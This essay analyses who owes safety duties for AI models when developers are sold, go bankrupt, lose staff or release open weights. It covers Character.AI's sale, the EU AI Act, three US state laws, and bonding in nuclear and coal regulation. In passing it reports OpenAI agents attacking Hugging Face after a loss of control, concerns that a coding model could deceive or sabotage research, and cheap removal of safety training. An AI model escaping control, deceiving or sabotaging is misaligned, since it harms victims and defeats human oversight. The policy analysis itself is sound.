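Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Its investment banker had already approached 28 possible buyers. They liked the product and its users, but the lawsuits and investigations were a major obstacle to a deal, according to National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11*. In Hart and Zingales's model, a buyer pays full price for a company that harms outsiders. But a buyer of Character.AI might have had to pay for some of the harm, which made the company harder to sell.

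Bankruptcy can remove much of that cost. A court can approve a sale "free and clear" of claims against the seller, and the federal appeals court that covers Delaware allows such sales to wipe out successor-liability claims. According to the law firm Barclay Damon, the claims must arise from the property sold and be of a kind that money can satisfy. Victims can still claim against the bankrupt company, but they share its remaining assets with other creditors.

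A buyer can still accept liabilities by agreement. When General Motors sold its main business through bankruptcy in 2009, the new company took on liability for certain deaths and injuries involving GM vehicles, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York. The sale order protected the new company from other claims based on the old company's conduct. A buyer of Character.AI could agree to similar terms if the judge, the states or the creditors insisted.

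Bankruptcy usually halts lawsuits against the debtor, including those brought by injured families, but not a state's efforts to stop unlawful conduct. In a 1984 case, *Penn Terra*, an appeals court let Pennsylvania enforce an environmental order even though complying would cost the bankrupt company money. A state might therefore obtain an order to protect children but be unable to collect a fine. The buyer would be responsible for any harm it caused after taking over.

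In December Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, to buy its app. The price was $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The purchase includes the models and adult users' chat histories. In Senate testimony the year before, Garcia (2025) had complained about chatbots with a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

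A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected that the contract would not require the buyer to honour Character.AI's privacy promises or users' requests to delete their data, as IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reported. The contract excludes data that the law already required Character.AI to delete, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026), but that clause may not protect users whose deletion requests rested only on a company promise.

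The states have already had some effect on the sale. After they warned that it would include more than 2.1 million minors' accounts, Character.AI said it would not transfer any account or data belonging to anyone under 18. As in OpenAI's restructuring, the enforcers could bargain because the deal had not closed. The court set a sale hearing for December 7 and 8 (Infobae, *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra*, 2026). On December 3 the states and a court-appointed privacy watchdog asked to delay it by a week (Geoghegan, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, 2026).

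### Staff leave, but the duties stay

Disney's part in the bankruptcy closely resembles Google's deal. In September 2026, Disney hired most of Character.AI's remaining employees and let them keep the app running temporarily. It also agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence and some related rights. Disney would not acquire the app, the finished chatbot models or any user data. Smirks and Pangs would take on the duties to existing users, but the only person its contract requires it to hire is Character.AI's top lawyer.

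Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection in March 2024 divided the duties in a similar way. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who ran Inflection, along with most of his staff, and licensed the company's models. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, and its responsibility to Pi's users. Both companies had signed the White House's voluntary AI safety commitments in 2023, so the staff who left joined an employer that had made the same promises. Inflection still had its own commitments to keep, but it had lost most of the people who could carry them out.

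A customer or regulator could require a developer, perhaps by contract, to keep a certain number of qualified safety engineers and to suspend the product if it falls below that number. This would be easy to check, and it would give a company like Google or Disney a reason to leave enough engineers behind if it needed the product to keep running. It would not help much if the new employer cared only about the researchers.

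### Liability as a commitment device

Unlike the protections in the earlier cases, liability doesn't depend on someone foreseeing a problem and writing a rule for it. Nobody had to draft a clause in 2021 about children who fall in love with chatbots, because a jury can decide afterwards whether a company took reasonable care. This makes liability useful when contracts are incomplete. It can also apply to a buyer who has signed nothing, because anyone who runs a chatbot service can be liable for their own carelessness.

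Liability also gives enforcement power to people with a personal reason to use it. Garcia owned no shares in Character.AI and had no contractual right to supervise it, but she could sue both companies and demand their internal documents.

But she could do so only after her son had died. A possible payout deters a company only if its managers expect victims to sue and win, and proving causation can be hard. Setzer's therapist, who didn't know that he used the app, had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Character.AI could have argued that he would have died anyway. Causation may be even harder to prove when a model gives advice to a criminal who could have found it elsewhere. The penalty must then be much larger to have the same deterrent effect, as in the earlier worked example.

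Private settlements weaken the public benefit of a lawsuit. Other users may learn nothing about what went wrong, and the company avoids a ruling that other victims could use. A grieving family still has good reason to settle, since it avoids years of litigation and a possible defeat. A settlement can also include new safety duties. Character.AI and the families' lawyers promised to keep working on youth safety, but judging by what is public, users cannot enforce that promise. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, welcomed the settlements but warned against treating them as the end of the matter.

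### The case for larger damages

Supporters of stronger liability think companies will take more care if they have to pay for more of the harm they cause. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) compares the new suits with those that changed the tobacco industry. Chatbot companies have fewer defences than social media companies had. Courts have refused chatbots the protection of Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

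Ordinary damages still can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than it could pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of something much worse. The punitive damages would be for that larger risk, and courts could award them even if the developer had not acted maliciously or recklessly.

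Suppose a developer releases a model with a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 10 percent chance of causing a $5 million accident. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million (1/10,000 × $1 trillion), but the developer has little reason to count most of it. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages after the accident, the developer expects to pay $100 million (0.1 × $1 billion) for the risk of catastrophe. It then has a reason to fix the flaw if the fix costs less than that.

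Garcia's case would be a poor candidate for such an award. Her son's death was a terrible harm, but it did not obviously show that the chatbot could cause a catastrophe no company could pay for. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a better candidate, because the known damage was limited but OpenAI had lost control of highly capable systems.

Weil's proposal might need a change in constitutional doctrine before it could take full effect. The US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful, and the award in this example is 200 times the compensation.

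The calculation also depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the true chance were one in a million, the $1 billion award would be 100 times too high. Courts estimate uncertain losses in other cases, but they usually have records of similar accidents to rely on. A developer facing such awards might withhold a useful model, especially because it would pay for the full expected harm while other people received much of the benefit. But setting punitive damages at zero is also an error if the risk is real, so these objections are a better argument for cautious estimates than for ignoring the risk.

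Also, the smaller accident may never happen. If a flaw first appears in a catastrophe, the courts will have had no earlier case in which to award damages for it.

Larger awards would also make deals like Google's more attractive to companies that want to avoid liability. A developer could move its best people and technology to another firm and leave the app in a company with too little money to pay a judgment. Character.AI estimated its assets at $50 million to $100 million when it filed for bankruptcy, so it could not have paid a $1 billion award. To deter such a company, the law would also have to make the firms that profit from its technology liable, as Garcia tried to do, or require someone to set aside money for awards beforehand.

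## Released, modified and sold models: who owes the duty under licences and statutes

Google had to negotiate with Character.AI for a licence to its models, and the contract could have included safety duties. Anyone can download an open-weight model and pass it on without negotiating with the developer, who can't recall the copies, see how people use them or cut off someone who misuses them.

Before release, the developer can still attach conditions to the download and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Legislators in Europe and three American states have also put duties into law. They had to choose whether a duty stays with the company that trained the model or moves to whoever changes or buys it.

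### Llama's licence

Meta's licence for its Llama models is the best-known attempt to limit what people do with a downloaded model. It includes an acceptable use policy that bans military use, espionage, weapons development and other activities. Anyone who uses or distributes Llama accepts the terms by doing so, and anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include the licence. On paper, the conditions therefore apply to each new holder.

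Only Meta can enforce the rules in its Llama licence, and a person harmed by misuse has no rights under it. If a user breaks the rules, Meta may end the licence, which obliges the user to delete the model, and it can sue in California. Meta has little reason to sue on a harmed person's behalf, because it gives Llama away and loses hardly any revenue when someone breaks the terms. Its case may also be weak. American copyright law protects human authorship, and it is unsettled whether that covers parameters a computer has calculated. Without copyright, Meta would have to rely on contract law, and someone who got the model from a friend might argue that he never agreed to the terms.

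In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. Meta is not known to have sued, and a Californian court could hardly make an army institute in Beijing delete files from its computers. The researchers had described their work in a published paper, which made the breach unusually easy to prove, but they seem to have faced no penalty.

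A few days later Meta announced an exception to the same ban, allowing American national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Meta may have had good reasons for the exception, but it did not need anyone else's agreement to make it.

Meta's licence probably restrains large companies, which have lawyers and assets and don't want a dispute with Meta. But anyone who dislikes the terms can pick another model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows any use.

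### How long built-in safeguards last

A downloaded model keeps its training, just as Claude Gov kept Anthropic's training when the Pentagon received it. But anyone who has the parameters can train the model further, and it takes very little of this training to undo its refusals.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether safeguards in open-weight models can withstand tampering. In 2024 Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of several models with a handful of examples, for less than a dollar. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that techniques for making models resist such tampering were still inadequate, and that removing the safeguards took minutes. These experiments used models that are now old, and someone may yet find a technique that lasts. Until then, a developer should assume that determined users can remove any safeguards it builds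 into an open-weight model.

Qi and colleagues also succeeded with a closed model, through the service OpenAI offered customers for adapting it. Gomes goes a little too far in concluding that restricting open release misses the real weakness, which is the ability to retrain a model at all. A company that retrains models for its customers can inspect their training data, test the result and close an account. It can do all this again after a mistake, while the developer of an open-weight model has only one chance, before release.

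### Europe's line for modifiers

The European Union's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also document the model for regulators and for the companies that build on it.

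The law requires more of providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must also test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An open-source licence can excuse a provider from some paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

These duties last for the model's lifetime. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats everything the provider does after the main training run starts, including changes made after release, as work on the same model. A provider can't escape the duty to keep assessing risks by renaming an updated version. It also can't avoid the systemic-risk category by arguing that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the category depends on what the model can do.

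According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, another company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes it does when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and another company trains it further with 10^24. The company has added

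*10^24 / (5 × 10^25) = 0.02*,

or 2 percent. To become a provider it would have to use more than about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, roughly 17 times as much. A training run of that size would be enough by itself to create a model that the law presumes to pose systemic risk.

If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing power the developer used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 operations to the same model has used only 10 percent of the original amount, so it becomes a provider only if it can't find out or estimate that amount. Developers who keep their training figures secret therefore make their customers more likely to become providers.

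A rule based on computing power makes sense for changes that add capabilities, since those tend to take a lot of it. It works badly for removing safeguards. Retraining a model of 100 billion parameters on a few dozen short examples might take around 10^17 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold in this example. Gomes calls this a blind spot. The Commission could try to close it by arguing that removing safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk, whatever computing power it takes. But its own FAQ says that companies become providers "specifically when" they pass the one-third threshold, which would give a modifier a good counterargument. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could read the law differently.

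A company that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes. But if the model is a systemic-risk model, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The original developer may also have to comply, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out.

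A developer can also shift its duties by excluding the EU market in its licence, even though it is the company that knows how the model works. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a developer whose model ends up in someone else's European product keeps the model duties unless it has explicitly excluded that market.

### Article 25 and high-risk systems

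The AI Act also regulates finished systems that people use for sensitive purposes, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Under Article 25, another company that puts its name on such a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes its provider. A company also becomes the provider if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants could become a provider this way, even if it did no training.

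The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must give the new provider the information and technical help it needs to comply. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

This is a better way to pass on a duty than counting operations, because whoever chooses a dangerous use becomes responsible for it. It still wouldn't have helped with ChatBIT, because the Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes.

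| What another company does | Original developer | The other company |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the unchanged model into a product | Keeps the model duties, unless it has excluded the EU | Owes the duties for the product |
| Trains the model further, below the one-third line | Keeps the model duties | No model duties |
| Goes over the line with an ordinary model | Keeps its own duties | Must document its changes |
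| Goes over the line with a systemic-risk model | Keeps its own duties | Owes all systemic-risk duties |
| Gives a system a high-risk purpose | Must help, unless it ruled out such use | Becomes the provider of the system |

The rule in the last row has little effect yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

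The table also has no row for a company that buys a model outright and keeps selling it unchanged. The buyer didn't develop the model, and the seller has already placed it on the market, which the law defines as making it available there for the first time. The definition of a provider therefore doesn't clearly cover the buyer, though a court might well hold the buyer responsible anyway.

### Three American laws

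California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text is in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315, which became Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

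All three laws are mainly about transparency. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers, meaning those that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing such risks. None of the laws requires a state licence or lets an official stop a release. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, the first such requirement in any state according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

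| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but plans and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When a model changes owner | No special rule | New disclosure statement | New disclosure statement |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
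| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

California's SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. The Pentagon could therefore override some of the law's duties through the terms of its contracts to buy models.

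### The clause New York dropped

New York's legislators originally planned for the sale of a model. Under the early bill text published by the New York State Legislature, a person who received "full intellectual property rights" to a frontier model would become the large developer and take on its duties, provided the seller kept none of those rights. The clause was still in the bill when the legislature sent it to the governor in 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*.

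The clause on buyers is not in New York's final RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the whole original article, and that the governor signed the new version that March. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted that the amendment would largely bring New York into line with California, whose law has no such clause. Legislators may have lost the clause by copying California's definitions, without deciding that buyers should be exempt.

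The old clause came straight after an exemption for universities, so it may have been meant mostly for companies that bought models from them. A buyer could have avoided becoming the developer by letting the seller keep a copy of the model, or any right to use one, because the seller would then not have transferred everything. Google's licence from Character.AI, for example, would not have made Google the developer. A developer could also have escaped its duties by selling everything to a company with no staff and no money. A clause that made the buyer responsible without releasing the seller would have been better.

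New York and Illinois now require a new disclosure statement "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". Regulators therefore learn about the sale, but the requirement doesn't make the buyer a developer. The penalty for operating a model without a current statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Although the penalty clause covers "any person", which could be read to include a buyer, only large frontier developers have to file a statement.

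### A buyer who trained nothing

All three laws put their duties on whoever trained the model. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Whether these laws cover a buyer therefore depends on what it buys and what it has done before.

Suppose a start-up with revenue of $100 million has trained a frontier model, and someone wants to take it over.

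If a large technology company buys the start-up's shares, the start-up keeps its duties because it is still the legal person that trained the model. The purchase also adds to those duties, which no other transfer of control in these laws does. The buyer's revenue now counts towards the $500 million threshold, so the start-up will probably have to publish and follow a safety plan from the following year at the latest.

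If the technology company buys only the model, its duties depend on whether it has trained a frontier model itself. If it has, it is already a frontier developer, and its safety plan must cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models". That phrase could reasonably include a model the company owns and sells, although the company could object that it means only the models it trained.

If the buyer is an investment fund that has never trained a model, none of the three laws clearly applies to it, so it could sell access to the model in all three states without a safety plan. The start-up is still a frontier developer because it trained the model. But it must report incidents only for "its" frontier models, and it no longer owns this one, so possibly nobody has to report an incident involving it. The fund would still be liable for its own carelessness under ordinary law, but as an asset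 buyer it would usually not be responsible for the start-up's old debts.

The answer is less clear if the fund trains the model a little further. SB 53 counts the operations from the original training run together with those from any later training, so a slightly modified frontier model is still a frontier model, and the fund has done some of its training. California also tells courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes. But the definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of computing power, and the fund has used only a tiny part of it. If a little retraining were enough, any student who adapted an open-weight frontier model would also be a frontier developer, which the legislators can hardly have intended.

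Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's version as excluding companies that only use, license, host or build on other people's models. That seems right for ordinary customers, but it would be strange if the sole owner of a powerful model had no more duties than they do.

Legislators could fix this by extending the law to anyone who acquires control of a frontier model and offers it to others. They would have to limit the rule to those who acquire exclusive rights or to large businesses, so that it didn't cover everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

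### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own safety plan therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that the company had not put them in place.

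OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that this one had not shown that ability in tests. It admitted that its plan was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 has become public. The attorney general's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack brings no separate claim under that law.

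A new owner could exploit the same weakness, because the developer writes the plan that the law then requires it to follow. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Under SB 53, a large developer may change its plan at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A buyer that takes over the company inherits the duty to have a plan, but it can weaken a strict one within weeks. The public would at least learn of the change, which did not happen when xAI gave up its public purpose.

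### Should the original developer keep the duty?

One reason to leave the duty with the developer is that it knows more about the model. It chose the training data, ran the tests and saw the results, whereas someone who downloads the model may know little beyond what the developer has published. The developer is also easy to find and usually has money. The people who remove safeguards may be anonymous, and a court order against one of them doesn't stop the others. Most importantly, only the developer can decide not to release the model. If it bears no responsibility for what happens after release, it has little reason to ask how people will misuse a model it can't take back.

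Developers' defenders answer that a company can't control strangers and that it is unfair to hold it responsible for changes it didn't make and can't detect. New York's law partly reflects this view, since it leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else caused the harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act, she also announced that a report on an incident involving a model altered by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge.

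A developer that must pay for every misuse might also stop releasing models. Suppose releasing an open-weight model would earn the developer $20 million, be worth $200 million to its users, and cause $50 million of expected harm through misuse. Society would gain $170 million (20 + 200 − 50), but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $30 million, so it would not release the model. If the expected harm were $300 million instead, the release would leave society $80 million worse off, but a developer that paid for none of the harm would still release the model to earn its $20 million.

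So neither extreme works, and much depends on the size of the harm, which is the hardest number to estimate. Gomes emphasises the benefits of release. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and just 30 of those have the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. For many of the others, a downloaded model may be the only AI they can run without depending on a foreign supplier. Gomes also expects that if governments restrict release, people will turn to smuggled chips, offshore services and models from countries with looser rules, where nobody can monitor them.

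American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. This shows that people evade chip controls, but not how many would-be criminals would get an equally capable model elsewhere if one developer withheld its own. That number probably depends on how far ahead the developer is. Withholding a model achieves little if it is no better than those already available, but could give defenders extra months if it is the first able to help with a serious attack.

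It seems best to assign each duty to whoever can carry it out. Before release, the developer can test a model with its safeguards removed, since it should expect someone to remove them, and withhold the model if it fails. Anyone who alters a model or puts it to a new use should answer for that choice, however little computing power it took. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach. According to Gomes, it makes those who deploy modified models liable for defects, and it covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. But it will do little against modifiers who are anonymous or have no money, so most of the protection still has to come before release.

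### When the host is sold

After an open-weight model is released, the website that hosts it is often the only place where anyone can still limit access to it. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models in 2025. If one turns out to be dangerous, the company can delete it or restrict who may download it. This doesn't affect copies people already have, but it makes new copies harder to find, which may be enough to stop casual misuse.

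Hugging Face owes few duties under the laws described above. It didn't train most of the models it hosts, so it isn't their frontier developer in the United States or their provider in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content, but a model isn't illegal merely because someone has removed its safeguards. Hugging Face decides most removals under its own rules, and whoever owns the company can change those rules.

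In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the platform open, according to The Next Web. Developers who feared that Nvidia would shut out its competitors had reason to welcome the promise, but it may also make Nvidia less likely to remove dangerous models. Nvidia also earns money when people run models on its chips, so it has a financial reason to want more downloads, whoever makes them. It may still remove dangerous models, out of conscience or to avoid a scandal, and it has more money to spend on checking them than Hugging Face had.

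The purchase would also matter for the solution Gomes prefers, which is to build controls into chips to verify what someone is running and limit large jobs that nobody has checked. Such controls would do nothing about the many chips already in use, and nobody has tried them on a large scale. If they worked, the company best placed to install them would also own the website that distributes the models. It could then do more than anyone else to stop misuse after release, but no outsider could make it do so unless a government had put that duty on whoever runs the site and makes the chips.

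## Bonds and trust funds: lessons from reactors and mines

A law can make the buyer of an AI model responsible for it, but a buyer with no money may be unable to meet its duties. Regulators of nuclear power and coal mining have faced this problem for decades. A reactor must be guarded and dismantled long after it stops producing revenue, and someone has to restore the land after a mine runs out of coal. Both industries rely on financial assurance, which is money, a bond or a guarantee that the owner provides in advance to cover the cost of a duty if the owner fails to carry it out.

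### The Vermont Yankee trust

The owner of an American reactor builds up a decommissioning trust, usually with money collected from electricity customers, to pay for dismantling the plant and removing its radioactive material. Vermont Yankee began operating in 1972 and shut down in December 2014. By March 2018 its decommissioning trust held $559.7 million and a separate site restoration trust held $30.9 million, according to the Vermont Public Utility Commission's *Order Approving Acquisition of Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, Inc* (2018). As far as the commission knew, Entergy had added nothing to the decommissioning trust since buying the plant.

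Entergy planned to let the trust grow before starting the work in 2053, or possibly as late as 2068. NorthStar, a demolition company, offered to buy the plant, start by 2021 and finish by the end of 2030. The spent fuel would stay on the site until the federal government took it away.

NorthStar estimated that decommissioning would cost $498 million, restoring the site $25 million, and looking after the fuel $288 million. It expected to recover the fuel costs from the government, which had broken its contract to collect the fuel. Entergy expected to withdraw another $66.5 million from the decommissioning trust by the end of 2018, which would leave about $493 million before any investment gains. The trust would therefore hold about as much as the estimated cost of decommissioning, with little to spare if something went wrong.

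### What Vermont got for its approval

Entergy sold the company that owned the reactor, so that company kept the trust, the fuel and the land, but the group behind it changed. Entergy's parent had assets of nearly $46 billion, while NorthStar's group had about $380 million and had never led a nuclear decommissioning. The sale needed approval from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which checked the buyer's skills and finances, and from Vermont's commission, which had to find that the sale would promote the public good. Either commission could have blocked the sale, whereas California's attorney general gets notice of a change of control at OpenAI but cannot veto it.

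Vermont's agencies and the companies first disagreed about whether the money was enough. In March 2018 they signed an agreement that included these guarantees:

| Guarantee | Amount | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Entergy tops up the site restoration trust | To $60 million | At the sale |
| NorthStar's main company promises further funds | Up to $140 million | If the work needs more money |
| NorthStar pays into an escrow account | $55 million | With the state's consent |
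| Orano, the contractor for the reactor itself, gives a guarantee | $25 million | In support of the work, normally until the reactor vessel leaves the site |
| Pollution insurance | $30 million | If workers find unknown or poorly understood non-radioactive pollution |
| Letter of credit | $25 million | If NorthStar starts or finishes late |

NorthStar also had to obtain performance bonds, or something equivalent, on about $400 million of subcontracted work.

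The $140 million guarantee is the largest but also one of the weakest, because NorthStar is most likely to need it when its own business is in trouble. The escrow money is safer because NorthStar has already handed it over. Entergy's wealth was less reassuring than it looked, though, because a parent company's money helps only up to the amount it has promised to pay, and Entergy's parent had guaranteed only $60 million in total for decommissioning, fuel and site restoration.

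The payment rules give NorthStar a strong reason to save money. The budget divides the project into more than 900 tasks, each with a fixed price. NorthStar withdraws the full price of each task, keeps whatever it doesn't spend, and pays for any overrun. It is in a similar position to the private prison owner in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, who keeps the savings from cutting quality. But much of the quality of NorthStar's work can be measured. NorthStar must remove most underground structures to a depth of at least four feet and keep any remaining radiation below a set dose. Vermont's agencies can inspect the site and the accounts, so NorthStar can't easily save money by leaving work undone.

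The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, still thought the guarantees were too small for the contamination workers might find. The Vermont Public Utility Commission accepted that some risk remained but decided waiting was at least as risky and would leave the problem to people who had never used the plant's electricity. In a later filing, NorthStar Vermont Yankee certified that its trust had enough surplus to decommission the fuel store as well, at 2025 prices. This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests the money had not run out.

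### Coal bonds and companies' own promises

American coal companies have had to restore the land they mine since 1977. A company must first give the regulator, usually a state agency, enough financial assurance for the agency to do the work itself. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the main kinds:

- With a surety bond, the mining company pays another firm to guarantee the work. If the mine's operator fails, the surety firm must pay the regulator or, if the regulator agrees, restore the land itself.
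- With a collateral bond, the company deposits cash or securities, or pledges other assets such as land.
- With a self-bond, the company promises to pay out of its own funds.

A self-bond sets no money aside, so it loses its value when the company goes bankrupt, which is when the state most needs it. Federal regulators allowed self-bonds in 1983 because they thought some coal companies were so sound that bankruptcy was unlikely. They also wanted rules that states could apply without hiring financial experts. One way to qualify was to have a net worth of at least $10 million. A company's self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States.

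These tests relied on companies' past finances. The Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement's *Petition To Initiate Rulemaking* (2016) found that some companies had qualified with year-old accounts only months before they went bankrupt. Companies had also pledged the same assets against several liabilities, which together far exceeded the assets' value. Wyoming approved Arch Coal for self-bonding in September 2015, and Arch filed for bankruptcy four months later, according to the American Geosciences Institute (2016).

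Corporate groups could also get around the tests, because a subsidiary could qualify on its own accounts even if its parent was failing and might drain its assets. A presentation published by the Center on Global Energy Policy quotes the defence that Peabody and Arch might not qualify themselves, but the subsidiaries guaranteeing their bonds did.

### The bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016

Three of the largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion in self-bonds between them. Wyoming ordered Alpha in 2015 to replace a $411 million self-bond, but Alpha went bankrupt without doing so. The state let it keep mining with no valid assurance, because a working mine would at least earn money for restoring the land. Enforcing the order could have left Alpha unable to restore the land at all.

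In return, Wyoming got a priority claim on Alpha's assets, worth $61 million according to GAO and $67 million according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. The state accepted similar deals from Arch, for $75 million against $486 million of liabilities, and from Peabody, for $127 million against $790 million. If the companies had abandoned their obligations while in bankruptcy, these claims would have covered only about 15 or 16 percent of the liabilities.

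All three instead agreed to replace their self-bonds when they left bankruptcy. Peabody obtained about $1.26 billion in surety bonds, according to its lawyers, Jones Day (2017), and paid $14.5 million into Indiana's bond pool, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. An Arch spokesperson said surety firms had plenty of capacity at reasonable rates (quoted in WORC's *Arch Coal Commits to Replace Risky Self-Bonds*). That weakens the argument that coal companies couldn't afford proper bonds, although a company is less risky for a surety firm to bond after bankruptcy has reduced its debts.

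So the companies paid for the new bonds, and taxpayers don't appear to have paid for restoring these companies' mines. National Mining Association spokesman Luke Popovich pointed out in Courthouse News that GAO had not cited "a single instance" of a self-bonded company failing to restore its land. But that outcome depended on the companies wanting to keep mining, which required the states' permission.

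Some coal companies that insured themselves against claims for black lung, a disease caused by coal dust, went bankrupt without enough collateral to cover them. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020) reports that the bankruptcies of Alpha, James River Coal and Patriot Coal shifted an estimated $865 million of these liabilities to a federal fund. The three companies had put up $27.4 million in collateral, about 3 percent of that sum. Alpha had put up $12 million against $494 million in liabilities. The fund pays the miners, but it has borrowed from the US Treasury almost every year since 1979. Alpha kept its promise to restore the land, while the public took over its promise to the miners. One likely reason is that Alpha needed bonds to keep mining but did not need the goodwill of former miners.

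The rules did not change immediately. In August 2016 federal regulators advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds, but they withdrew the advice the next year after the president ordered a review of rules that burdened energy production.

### Which AI duties could carry a bond

A bond works best when someone can estimate what a duty will cost and check whether the owner has carried it out. Some AI duties nearly meet these conditions. The terms below are one possible design.

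| Duty | How to set the amount | What releases the money | What forfeits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to incidents | An outside firm's price for keeping a team on call | The new owner's team passes an unannounced drill | The owner misses an agreed deadline for containing an incident |
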